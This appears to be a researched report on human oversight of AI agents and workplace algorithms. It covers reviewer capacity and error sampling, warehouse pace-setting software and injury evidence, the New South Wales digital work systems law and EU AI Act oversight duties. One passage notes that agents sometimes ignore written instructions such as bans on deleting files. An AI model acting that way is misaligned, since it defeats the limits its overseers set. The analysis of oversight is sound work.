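Suppose a worker supervises six agents, each agent returns a result every 30 minutes, and a careful check takes 10 minutes. The agents return 12 results an hour, which would take two hours to check, so the worker can't check them all carefully, however hard they try.

In general, the number of agents that one person can check properly is

*N* = *u* × *T* / *c*

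where *T* is the time between an agent's results, *c* is the time a careful check takes, and *u* is the share of working time available for checking. Even someone who did nothing but check could manage only three agents (30 / 10). If the worker needs 20 minutes of each hour to write instructions, answer the agents' questions and rest, *u* is two-thirds and the limit is two agents. If one result in five also needs a correction and a second full check, the average time per result rises to 12 minutes. Two agents then need 48 minutes an hour, which is already too much.

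Over a 40-hour week, six agents return 480 results that would take 80 hours to check, but the worker has only about 27 hours for checking. The following rates are invented to compare the choices. One result in ten has a serious silent defect, and a careful check catches three-quarters of these defects. If the worker looks at all 480 results, each gets 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and this quicker check catches a quarter. Automatic tests, if used, catch half of the defects before the worker sees them, but the rest are harder to spot, so a careful check catches only half of those.

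| Choice | Results | Defects caught | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, with a careful check of everything | 160 | 12 of 16 | 4 |
| Six agents, with a careful check of a random third | 480 | 12 of 48 | 36 |
| Six agents, with a careful check of the riskiest third, which contains half the defects | 480 | 18 of 48 | 30 |
| Six agents, with automatic tests and then a careful check of a random third | 480 | 28 of 48 | 20 |
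| Six agents, with a quick look at everything | 480 | 12 of 48 | 36 |

With these values, a quick look at everything catches no more defects than a careful check of a random third. The random sample is still the better choice because it lets the employer estimate how many defects remain. If the worker finds 12 defects in 160 results, the 320 unchecked ones probably contain at least another 24. A quick look at all 480 gives the employer no way to estimate how many of the approved results are defective.

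Superficial approval also makes later work worse, because agents build on what the worker has accepted. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents handled a series of requests on the same software. After one unverified mistake, the failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points, nearly tripling. Some of the increase occurred because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. But agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often on the same requests when they started from the human developers' correct code.

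Using two agents lets the smallest share of defects through (2.5 percent of results, compared with 4.2 percent for automatic tests plus sampling). It also produces only a third as much work, so employers who bought agents to increase output will be tempted to choose another option from the table. They should rule out a sixth option, in which the worker still tries to check everything by working through lunch and in the evening.

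### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Applying the hierarchy of controls would mean first limiting what the agent can do. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed listed actions the agent must never take, such as deleting files, or let it work only in an isolated copy of the system. If an agent has no permission to delete the customer database, its supervisor doesn't have to catch it before it does so. Such limits work only if the system enforces them, because agents sometimes ignore written instructions.

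**Limits on agents per person** follow from the arithmetic above, but there seems to be no published trial of them. In the BCG survey, people reported higher productivity with up to three AI tools and a sharp drop with four or more. The survey compared numbers of tools, not agents, and doesn't establish the right number for anyone. The developers in Long and colleagues' interviews most commonly ran three agents at once, but even three would be too many in the example above. An employer can calculate a limit by timing some careful checks in its own workplace.

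A better dashboard can help a person keep track of more agents without improving how well they check the agents' work. Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. With it, 16 developers ran an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest moment, compared with 2.31 without it, and completed 63 percent more tasks per minute. They didn't feel significantly more in control. The experiment didn't require them to review code, so it can't show whether the dashboard affects how many errors they catch.

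Protected review time has some indirect support, since the participants who dealt with silent defects took nearly twice as long. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) recommends fixed time windows for review, based on experience with industry partners and eight sources, seven of them posts by practitioners. But these windows are partly meant to keep review from taking up more and more time. If an employer fixes the hours for checking without limiting the number of results, each result gets less attention.

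Research on vigilance offers good general support for **breaks**, but nobody seems to have tested a schedule for people who supervise agents. The Berkeley researchers suggest keeping AI work to set blocks of the day and pausing before difficult decisions. According to O'Reilly, the programmer Steve Yegge recommends working with agents for no more than four or five hours a day, though this is one person's opinion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks with and without AI, and shifts for long or high-stakes jobs. Rotation also keeps up the skills that checking requires. They argue from earlier research and do not test these measures.

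Many people already try to check an AI agent's work more carefully when the stakes are higher, but this leaves a tired or hurried worker to decide what counts as low-stakes. An employer can decide this in advance, for example by requiring a second person to approve any change to payroll and letting drafts of internal notes through unchecked.

Feedback on missed errors may be the most promising remedy, and it has the most direct experimental support. After their first three tasks, participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study saw how their code had performed. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They checked no more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. A visible failure also seemed to sharpen attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately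 after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter result comes from only six people.

An employer can provide such feedback by planting known errors in agents' output, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and treating a missed error as a sign that the worker needs a break, a different task or more training. The planted errors must never reach a customer. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring how well people supervise is a form of workplace surveillance. If line managers used the results in performance reviews, the monitoring would add to workers' strain.

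Most failures in the experiment happened because people never asked what specifically could be wrong. Workers could write down two or three ways the result might fail before they open it, then check for each. This would be easy to try, but nobody has shown that it works for supervising agents.

### When checking is no longer worth the time

Some researchers and developers think this much checking is a mistake. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cautions that testing every output by default creates work that many interactions don't justify, and that when AI also writes the tests, people have to check those too. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that nobody would need to look at the code if the tests were guaranteed to be good. Dissanayake and colleagues agree that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

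The numbers support them once agents are reliable enough. If a share *p* of results are wrong and a check of *c* minutes catches a share *h* of the wrong ones, the worker spends *c* / (*p* × *h*) minutes for each error caught. The careful check in the example takes 133 minutes per error caught when one result in ten is wrong, and 222 hours when one in a thousand is. Catching one error in an internal report would rarely justify more than five weeks of someone's work, although catching one in software that sets a patient's drug doses easily could.

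Mitchell and colleagues point out that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They are replying to the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They also apply Bainbridge's warning about fading skills to agents. Fading skills are a good reason not to depend on a human check, but they don't show that checking every step is worthwhile. If people become worse at catching rare errors, they will spend even more time checking for each error they catch.

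An employer can justify checking less only if it knows how reliable the agent is, and it can't learn that from approvals that nobody took seriously. If a careful check catches three-quarters of defects, a worker would need to check about 4,000 randomly chosen results and find no defects to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in a thousand is wrong. At 160 checks a week, that takes 25 weeks. If the provider updates the model in the meantime, the earlier checks may no longer apply, so the employer would do better to keep checking a small random sample for as long as it uses the agent.

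## Warehouse algorithms and the New South Wales law on digital work systems

In many large warehouses, software determines which item a worker fetches next, how long that should take and who counts as slow. A line manager sees the results and decides what to do about them, and so supervises both the software and the workers. An unsafe pace gives workers bad backs and sore shoulders over months, and seldom causes a sudden accident. During those months, the line manager's screen may show only that the workers are meeting their targets.

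### How software sets the pace

Warehouse pickers, who collect items for orders, usually carry handheld scanners. The scanner shows a shelf location, the picker scans the item, and the next location appears. Software uses the time stamp from each scan to calculate how fast each person is working, compares the result with a target and flags people who fall short. This is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor or evaluate work.

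In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon's French warehouse company for monitoring that it considered excessive. Amazon disputed the findings. The CNIL's decision describes three measures calculated from scanner data. The first flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which suggested rushing. The second flagged gaps in scanning of ten minutes or more, and the third flagged gaps of between one and ten minutes. The third measure would have given workers who knew about it a reason not to stop for two minutes to stretch a sore back.

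Software can increase repetition even if nobody raises a target. Say a picker needs 10 seconds to handle an item and 20 seconds to walk to the next one, which makes 120 items an hour. If robots bring the shelves to the picker and cut the time between items to 2 seconds, the same person handles 300 items an hour without moving any faster. The walking was tiring, but it gave the arms a rest between items.

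A target that depends on colleagues' speed can keep rising. Amazon says it has no fixed quotas and compares each worker's performance over a long period with that of the rest of their site. In a simplified version of such a system, the software flags the slowest 5 percent of 400 workers, or 20 people. If everyone works 10 percent faster to stay off the list, it still flags 20 people. The pace could become dangerous without any line manager choosing it.

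### From a faster pace to a musculoskeletal disorder

Musculoskeletal disorders are injuries and pain in muscles, tendons, joints, nerves and the back. NIOSH's 1997 review *Musculoskeletal Disorders and Workplace Factors* found strong evidence linking back disorders to lifting and forceful movement. It also found strong evidence linking carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve disorder of the wrist, to work that combines risk factors such as repetition and force.

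*Musculoskeletal disorders as a fatigue failure process* (Gallagher and Schall, 2017) compares the damage to metal weakening under repeated loads. Each movement does a little harm, and an injury develops when damage accumulates faster than the body repairs it. On this account, extra repetitions raise the risk of injury much more with heavy items than with light ones.

A modest increase in pace can remove a lot of rest. With a target of 250 items an hour, a picker has 14.4 seconds for each. If handling takes 10 seconds, the remaining 4.4 seconds add up to about 18 minutes of rest an hour. Raising the target by 20 percent, to 300 items, leaves only 2 seconds per item and cuts rest by almost half, to 10 minutes an hour. The picker could keep the longer pauses by moving faster, but faster movements usually take more force.

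Workers who control their own pace can slow down after a run of heavy boxes or when a shoulder starts to hurt. If the software counts every slow minute against them, they have a reason to keep going until the pain forces them to stop. This is Karasek's harmful combination of high demands and low control, and in a warehouse it can cause physical injury as well as stress.

### What Amazon's own researchers found

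The best-known evidence on pace and injury in such warehouses comes from Amazon's internal documents. The majority staff of the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, chaired by Bernie Sanders, drew on them for *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, published in December 2024. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024), the staff concluded that productivity targets and other policies put workers at risk of injury through exhaustion and repetitive stress. They highlighted two studies that Amazon undertook after warehouse injuries surged in 2019.

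Project Soteria, which began in 2020, examined two temporary pandemic policies at Amazon that gave workers more time off and paused discipline for those who were too slow. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* reports that the study team found a lower injury risk with both policies and asked Amazon to make them permanent. Company leaders refused because this might "negatively impact" productivity.

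In 2021, Project Elderwand sought a safe number of repetitions and estimated that a picker's risk of a lower-back injury rises beyond 1,940 repetitive movements per 10-hour shift, according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, a Washington Post article on Sanders' website. That averages about one movement every 19 seconds. If each item counts as one movement, a picker handling 300 items an hour would reach the limit after about six and a half hours. The committee's staff wrote that Amazon never introduced rules to enforce the limit because of concern about "customer experience", and that workers reported regularly exceeding it.

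Amazon calls the report's main premise "fundamentally flawed" and accuses the committee of twisting information to fit a false narrative. Common Dreams reports that the company considers the Soteria paper "analytically unsound", and that a second internal team suggested that workers' "frailty" was the real cause of the injuries. Amazon also says a pilot showed that the intervention proposed by the Elderwand study team was "ineffective" (Carrier Management, 2024).

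Frailty alone doesn't explain why the risk would fall when the rules changed. But in 2020 Amazon was also hiring quickly, which changed the workforce, and more time off let people already in pain stay at home. Either could have lowered injuries even if the pause in discipline had no effect. The Elderwand pilot is harder to judge. If the intervention brought workers below 1,940 movements and their backs were no better, the limit was probably wrong, but if they kept exceeding it, the pilot provides little evidence about the limit.

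RetailWire's *Senate Investigation Alleges Amazon Ignored Alarming Injury Warnings* (2024) reports the committee's figures that Amazon's warehouses recorded 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that its workers were twice as likely to get hurt as other warehouse workers. Both figures can be true because the industry average includes Amazon, which is large enough to raise it. Amazon replies that it compares itself with similar employers. That would be a fairer comparison if large warehouses differ from small ones in the goods they handle or the injuries they record, but it could also hide a hazard that all large warehouses share.

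Regulators have had mixed success against Amazon. Washington State's workplace safety agency cited the company for a hazardous pace of work, but by the end of 2024 a judge and the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals had thrown out the ergonomic citations. A few days after the Senate report, the US Department of Labor announced that it had settled ergonomic cases at ten Amazon sites. The company agreed to pay $145,000 and take measures against ergonomic hazards at its warehouses across the country. The payment is tiny for a company of Amazon's size, so any benefit to workers has to come from the measures. Neither outcome shows whether the pace was safe, because the Washington agency failed to prove its case and the federal agency settled.

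### Is the algorithm to blame?

Warehouse workers were hurting their backs long before they used scanners, so researchers would have to change one thing at a time to find out what the software adds to the risk.

| Possible cause | Could it exist without software? | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy or awkward items | Yes | Same pace, lighter items |
| A high quota | Yes, with a clipboard | Same items and software, lower target |
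| Discipline for slow work | Yes | Same target, no penalties |
| Tracking of every pause | Hardly | Same target and penalties, but counted once per shift |
| Automatic choice of the next task | Partly | Same target, but workers choose the order |

Amazon's pause in discipline comes closest to one of these comparisons. It offers limited evidence that the penalties are the cause, because pickers could presumably still get their tasks from the same software while Amazon wasn't punishing slow work. The European survey that linked AI-based monitoring to more reported accidents doesn't separate these causes.

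Software seems most likely to cause harm here by making an old practice, timing workers, cheaper. A foreman with a stopwatch can time a few people for an hour, while a scanner system can time everyone all day at almost no extra cost and act on gaps that a foreman would miss or forgive. The Amazon studies don't address whether a learned model does more damage than a simple formula with the same target, but an employer can lower the target without knowing the answer.

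### Line managers who can't follow the tool

To use the software's performance flags fairly, a line manager has to know how it calculates targets. Suppose it flags a picker as 15 percent below target. The picker may have spent the morning picking heavy sacks of dog food, had a blocked aisle or a faulty scanner, or be working with an injured shoulder. If the target already accounts for weight, the sacks don't explain the shortfall, but if it doesn't, the manager may discipline the picker for being given the heaviest work.

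For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It asked whether their firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers in any of 15 ways, such as assigning tasks, measuring work speed and penalising poor performance. Ninety percent of the American managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan.

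Nearly two-thirds of the managers whose firms used the tools had at least one concern about them, as the OECD explains in a later policy brief. The most common was unclear accountability for wrong decisions, which 28 percent reported. Another 27 percent reported that they couldn't follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share reported inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. (These groups overlap, because a manager could report several problems.)

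The 27 percent of managers who couldn't follow the logic may be an underestimate for complicated systems, because the OECD's definition also includes software that only collects data, such as a time clock, which is easy to understand. Managers also have to question a recommendation before they discover that they can't explain it. The survey recorded what managers noticed but didn't test whether they could explain the systems, so some may have overestimated or underestimated their own understanding.

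In the same survey, 60 percent of managers said the tools had improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information, speed and autonomy. They may be right, but they were judging their own work, as were the clinicians in the knee-scan experiment, who all denied that the AI had misled them. Almost 90 percent of managers said their firm had some safeguard, most often guidelines, and almost two-thirds of firms consulted workers. The OECD says researchers still need to find out which of these safeguards work. Consulting workers seems especially sensible in warehouses, because pickers know about problems such as the one with the dog food.

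### What the New South Wales Act requires

New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, has added this kind of software to its safety law. Its government introduced the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025* in November 2025, and it became law on 18 February 2026, according to NSW Parliament's page on the bill. The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform".

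This definition avoids a problem with laws that cover only AI. The OECD points out that many algorithmic management tools don't use AI, so the EU AI Act applies to only some of them. A work target can strain a picker's back just as much when a simple formula sets it as when AI does. But the definition is so broad that its limits are unclear. An earlier bill, which Mondaq describes, also listed "software". The Act omits the word, but this may make little difference because almost any software contains an algorithm.

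*Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, a summary by the state's safety regulator, SafeWork NSW, sets out two duties. Section 19 already requires a business to protect the health and safety of its workers as far as is reasonably practicable. A new paragraph makes clear that this includes risks from the business's use of digital work systems. The duty covers people whose work the business influences or directs as well as those it engages, which matters for delivery riders who get work through an app.

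The new section 21A deals with the allocation of work. A business must ensure, again as far as is reasonably practicable, that being allocated work by a digital work system doesn't put a worker's health and safety at risk. It must also consider whether the allocation creates or results in any of four risks, which Ashurst's *Australia's first specific safety laws* lists:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
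- excessive or unreasonable metrics for assessing and tracking workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discrimination

How strict the duties are depends on the meaning of "reasonably practicable". Under the existing state law, a business must weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, what it knows or ought to know about it, and what it could do about it. It considers cost last, and cost is an excuse only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a warehouse company in Sydney had an internal study that put the safe limit at 1,940 movements, it could hardly claim that it didn't know about the danger, and some loss of speed would not be a good enough reason to ignore the limit.

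Section 21A doesn't define "excessive" or "unreasonable". In *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, an article for the employers' association Business NSW, Greenwood (2026) wants the regulator's guidelines to define these terms. But the guidelines the Act requires are about inspections, so they may not specify how many picks an hour are excessive.

### The power to inspect

The most disputed part of the Act concerns entry permit holders, union officials permitted to enter workplaces over safety matters. Under section 118, a permit holder who suspects a breach of the safety law may require the business to give reasonable assistance to access and inspect a relevant digital work system. The permit holder must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow the guidelines. A company that refuses without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to A$66,770, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

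In *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, SafeWork NSW explains that permit holders could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one. The change adds only the assistance, which matters because software is harder to inspect than physical equipment. A permit holder can see a broken ladder without help, but needs someone to log in and find the right records to see how software sets a target.

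Only the Act's provisions for developing the guidelines started when it became law. In June 2026 SafeWork NSW was still consulting on those guidelines, and neither the new duties nor the inspection power had a start date. The regulator planned two rounds of talks with selected groups, then four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. The remaining provisions can start no earlier than a month after it publishes the final guidelines, and the government has to proclaim the date. It is odd that the duty to prevent excessive workloads has to wait for rules about union inspections. Until the new duties start, employers have only the older general duty to follow, though it already covers unsafe workloads.

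### The dispute over the law

The state government mainly argues that work demands must be safe whether a person or an algorithm makes them. In *Putting Safety First in the Digital Age*, the NSW Government cites accounts of apps penalising workers for taking breaks or refusing an unsafe route. It also cites more than 366 incidents involving food delivery riders, including seven deaths in the state. These figures show that riding is dangerous, but not how many of the incidents were related to an app, since a careless driver can hit a rider whatever the schedule.

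Unions argue that workers need someone on their side who can inspect the system. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) made a similar case nationally in November 2026. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that ACTU secretary Melissa Donnelly told senators that workers faced intrusive monitoring and opaque decisions with little real consultation. She also called for a regulator with enforcement powers over AI at work. The Policymaker's *Digitisation, not dehumanisation* defends the state's inspection power on the grounds that opaque systems can speed up work to an impossible pace, while the power applies only to safety concerns.

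Employers objected to the cost, to the break with nationally consistent safety laws and, above all, to union access. In *Heavy-Handed AI Rules Set to Slug NSW Business* (2026), Business NSW asked the government to let only SafeWork's own inspectors examine digital systems. Greenwood gives the example of some builders who run their whole business through one portal. A union permit holder looking into work allocation might also see the builder's profit margin on wages, or that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning, and the union could use either in a dispute.

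Employers did win some changes. The final Act requires public consultation on the guidelines, a month's delay before inspections and a review after a year, which Business NSW had asked for. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), the version the lower house sent to the upper house, required none of the three.

The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, which represents safety professionals, raised a different objection in *Calls for NSW Government to Rethink New Digital Safety Laws for Workplaces* (2026). It called the bill "fundamentally flawed" because it singles out technology and ignores the root cause, poor work design. The Amazon evidence partly supports this, since the suspected causes there are a fast pace and penalties for slowness, which a firm could impose without software. But three of the four risks in section 21A are workload,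 metrics and monitoring, which are matters of work design. The Act therefore covers much of what the institute wants, although an employer who sets the same quota on paper is subject only to the general duty.

### Could an outsider understand the system?

A permit holder might want to see a system's code or its logs, but the code would be much less useful if a learned model sets the targets. Even the model's developers might not be able to explain from the code why it gave one picker a target of 300 items an hour and another 250, and a permit holder is unlikely to learn more from it in a few hours.

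The logs are much more promising, because an inspector can use them to see how a model affected workers without understanding the model itself. An inspector could ask for a table with one row per worker and hour, listing the items assigned, their weight, the target, the pauses and any flags. From this, the inspector could work out how many shifts exceeded 1,940 movements, whether the target falls when the items get heavier, and whether flagged workers stopped taking breaks. An exported table would also partly address Greenwood's concern, because the permit holder would never see the builder's margins. The inspector would have to trust the employer to export everything relevant, and so should be able to check a sample against the live system.

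Linking the logs to injuries is harder. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 workers and 60 strain injuries a year, and people exceed a safe limit on 30 percent of shifts. If the risk doubles on those shifts, about 28 of the injuries will happen on them, compared with 18 if pace makes no difference. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. In a warehouse with 100 workers and six injuries, the numbers would be about three and two, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Strain also builds up, so a back damaged by a month of fast shifts may first give way on a slow one, and the comparison would then understate the effect of pace.

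An inspector must also suspect a breach before asking for any of this, but when a system is opaque, the best evidence of a breach may be in its logs. Complaints and injury records can provide some grounds for suspicion. The notice period is another weakness, because an employer could change the settings before the visit. The guidelines could reduce this problem by including a request for past versions of the targets and the dates they changed.

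The most useful finding might be that nobody on site can explain the target. According to an article in the legal journal LSJ, compliance is likely to depend partly on whether a business can explain how its digital system allocates work in practice. An employer who doesn't know whether the target allows for heavy items can hardly have considered whether it creates an excessive workload. Many employers buy their software, so they will have to get the explanation from the supplier, preferably before they sign the contract. The law firm Holding Redlich expects businesses to rely on suppliers for help with their assessments, and SafeWork NSW to focus mainly on education at first. The regulator plans to hire about 20 specialist inspectors for psychosocial hazards, whose work will include digital systems.

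### Safe Work Australia's guidance

On 23 July 2026 Safe Work Australia, the national body that drafts model safety laws but doesn't enforce them, published guidance on AI and digital technologies. Under the guidance, employers should manage these risks like any others, by eliminating them where they reasonably can and otherwise minimising them (Food Processing, *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*, 2026). The safety profession prefers this approach. The guidance applies existing duties without adding new ones.

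Its fact sheet, *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026), closely describes the warehouse problem. Monitoring that prevents workers from adjusting their pace to the circumstances can lead to high demands, low control and fatigue. Automating some physical tasks can leave people with more repetitive movements, as when robots bring shelves to the picker. Employers may also start using a tool they bought for safety to judge performance, such as identifying slow workers with a wearable sensor meant to warn of bad lifting posture.

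The fact sheet gives examples of hazards but no numbers, so an employer still has to decide what pace is safe. An employer applying the hierarchy of controls would start with the individual speed ranking. If a warehouse can plan its shifts from team totals, it can stop ranking individuals. It can also use lifting aids or smaller packages to reduce the force of each movement. The software that enforces a minimum pace could just as easily enforce a maximum, for example by moving a picker to a different task after 1,500 items. Job rotation ranks low in the hierarchy, but automating it means that a busy line manager doesn't have to remember it.

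National rules may follow. A review of Australia's model safety laws, published in October 2026, calls for a national strategy on AI that addresses surveillance, work allocation, work intensity and reduced control, according to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026). If Safe Work Australia develops model laws on the same subject, the New South Wales minister must review the state's Act. That review could eventually lead to the consistency employers have demanded.

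Safe Work Australia also warns that people may be responsible for automated decisions that they can't control or explain, and may have little authority to override them. A line manager who has to discipline a picker because the software flagged them is in this position. An employer could let line managers cancel a flag and record the reason, such as the picker having spent the morning picking dog food. If the same reason keeps turning up, the target is probably wrong, and the line manager can find this out without understanding how the software works.

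## The EU AI Act: human oversight as a legal duty

Unlike the New South Wales Act, the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Article 14 sets out what the provider must do for the supervisor, and Article 26 sets out what the deployer, usually the employer, must do. Neither article applies yet, because EU lawmakers postponed both in July 2026.

### Two routes to high-risk status

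The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add detail to the two earlier routes. Under the product route, an AI system that is a product or a safety component of one is high-risk only if EU law requires a third party to assess the product. AI that reads mammograms can be high-risk under this route because it is a medical device. So can AI that performs a safety function in a machine, although its manufacturer will have to meet the requirements through the Machinery Regulation.

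The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, where point 4 covers work. According to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, point 4 includes AI for recruiting people, for decisions on promotion, dismissal and terms of work, for allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance.

The European Commission's *Employment* gives worked examples of which AI systems are high-risk and which are not. A logistics company's shift planner is high-risk if it ranks workers by punctuality, how often they decline shifts and their managers' ratings, then gives the best shifts to those at the top. A courier company's system that tracks parcels and alerts an employee when one goes off course is not high-risk, because it supports workers without evaluating them. If the company started using the same alerts to rank its couriers,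 the system would probably become high-risk.

### What Article 14 requires

Suppose a warehouse with 400 workers buys such a shift planner. Each worker has five shifts a week, so the planner makes 2,000 assignments, and a line manager approves them. The line manager is therefore the supervisor. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the planner in a way that enables the line manager to do five things:

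- (a) understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Point (a) covers facts that the line manager can't see in a finished plan. For example, if the planner was trained on data from a year without night shifts, its first night plans may be little better than guesses, and the line manager needs to know this before approving them.

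Point (b) requires only awareness. The clinicians in the knee-scan experiment sometimes followed wrong output despite a warning. A provider could meet point (b) with a paragraph in the manual and a reminder on the screen without making the line manager any less likely to accept a bad plan.

Interpretation depends on details that seem trivial. If the planner gives a worker a reliability score of 62, the line manager has to know whether this means a 62 percent chance of turning up or a position in a ranking. Under point (c), the standard for enabling correct interpretation depends on the tools and methods available. This is realistic, but it lowers the standard where nobody has a good method, as with many learned systems.

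The power to override in point (d) is of little use without an alternative. A line manager who rejects one assignment has to find someone else for that shift, and one who rejects the whole plan on a Friday afternoon has to write 2,000 assignments by hand. Point (e) raises a similar problem, because stopping a planner, unlike stopping a truck, can leave Monday's shift dangerously understaffed. The planner's safe state might be a copy of last week's plan, which someone would have to prepare in advance.

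The provider only has to enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't have to show that any particular supervisor understands the system, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. Paragraph 1 is more demanding, because it requires a design that people can "effectively" oversee. On a strict reading, a planner that nobody can oversee in practice breaks the law even if its manual covers all five points. This reading seems better, since paragraph 2 says oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks. But the Act doesn't define "effectively" or set a numerical threshold for it, so a provider and an inspector could disagree about whether a planner complies.

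Lawmakers were more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The Act has no such rule for AI used to manage workers.

### What the employer has to do

Article 14 lets the provider either build oversight measures into the system or describe measures for the deployer to carry out, so some of the work can pass to the employer. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the employer's duties. The employer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the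 provider and the authorities. Before using the system, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

Article 26 is stricter than Article 14 on competence. Article 14 requires the provider to make it possible for supervisors to understand the system, while Article 26 requires the employer to appoint supervisors who have the necessary competence. An employer can fail in this duty because the provider's manual is poor.

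Employers also have duties under Directive 89/391/EEC, the EU's general law on safety and health at work since 1989. It requires them to assess all risks to workers, including those from their choice of equipment, and to avoid risks where they can before managing the rest. These duties already apply to every kind of software, and Article 26 of the AI Act does not change them.

The directive goes further than the AI Act by requiring employers to consult workers when introducing new technology. The Act only requires employers to inform workers about a high-risk system. The directive also protects the line manager, whom Article 26 treats as a safeguard, by requiring the employer to adapt work to the individual, particularly to relieve monotony and a fixed pace. This protection matters because a line manager with the competence and authority that Article 26 requires may still have far too many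 assignments to check.

### When only the provider can examine the system

The employer has to assess a planner whose inner workings it can't see. The provider knows the training data and can test the model, but knows little about this warehouse, its workers or their injuries. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known circumstances that may create risks, and oversight measures. Article 26 gives the employer no right to examine the model or run its own tests on it.

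Suppose that, according to the instructions, the planner leaves at least 11 hours between shifts, the EU's minimum daily rest, in 99.5 percent of assignments. With 2,000 assignments a week, that means 10 breaches. The employer can verify this by counting, without knowing anything about the model. But the effect on health depends on who gets the short rests. If they fall at random on 400 workers, each worker has one about every 40 weeks. If the planner gives them all to the 20 people who never decline a shift, each of those people has one about every two weeks.

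A provider could look for this pattern before selling the planner by entering invented workers who differ only in how often they decline shifts. An employer can run the same test only if the software and the contract allow it. Otherwise, it has to wait for the pattern to appear in its own records, and by then some workers will already have lost sleep. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short when harm builds up slowly, as with a back disorder.

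An employer that changes the purpose of a general AI system and so makes it high-risk becomes its provider and gets better access to it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that buys a finished shift planner has no such right, though it has the same duty to protect its workers.

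Employers can narrow the gap themselves by asking for test results before signing the contract and by running the planner alongside the old schedule for a month without acting on its plans. They can also add a simple rule that rejects any plan with less than 11 hours' rest. This protects workers better than asking the line manager to spot 10 short rests among 2,000 assignments.

### What changed in July 2026

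Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including worker management, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Lawmakers cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. The Act applies to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the European Union's explanatory text, if one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. A warehouse could therefore buy a planner in 2029 that is exempt from Articles 14 and 26 because another customer bought the same one in November 2027. Whether a planner stays exempt will depend largely on which software updates count as significant changes. For safety, any update that alters how a planner ranks people should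 count, even if the screens look the same.

The regulation also narrowed the test for safety components. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control does not qualify. The explanatory text adds that the provider determines the intended purpose, but under another new paragraph, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its intended purpose. Software that chooses the fastest route for a hospital's delivery robot would therefore still qualify if a bad route could send the robot into people. The narrowing may be modest, provided that authorities consider what happens when the software fails and not only the purpose the provider states.

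Under a third change, providers and deployers no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. They only have to take measures to support its development, without having to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. This matters less for supervisors of high-risk systems, because Article 26, once it applies, will require them to be competent.

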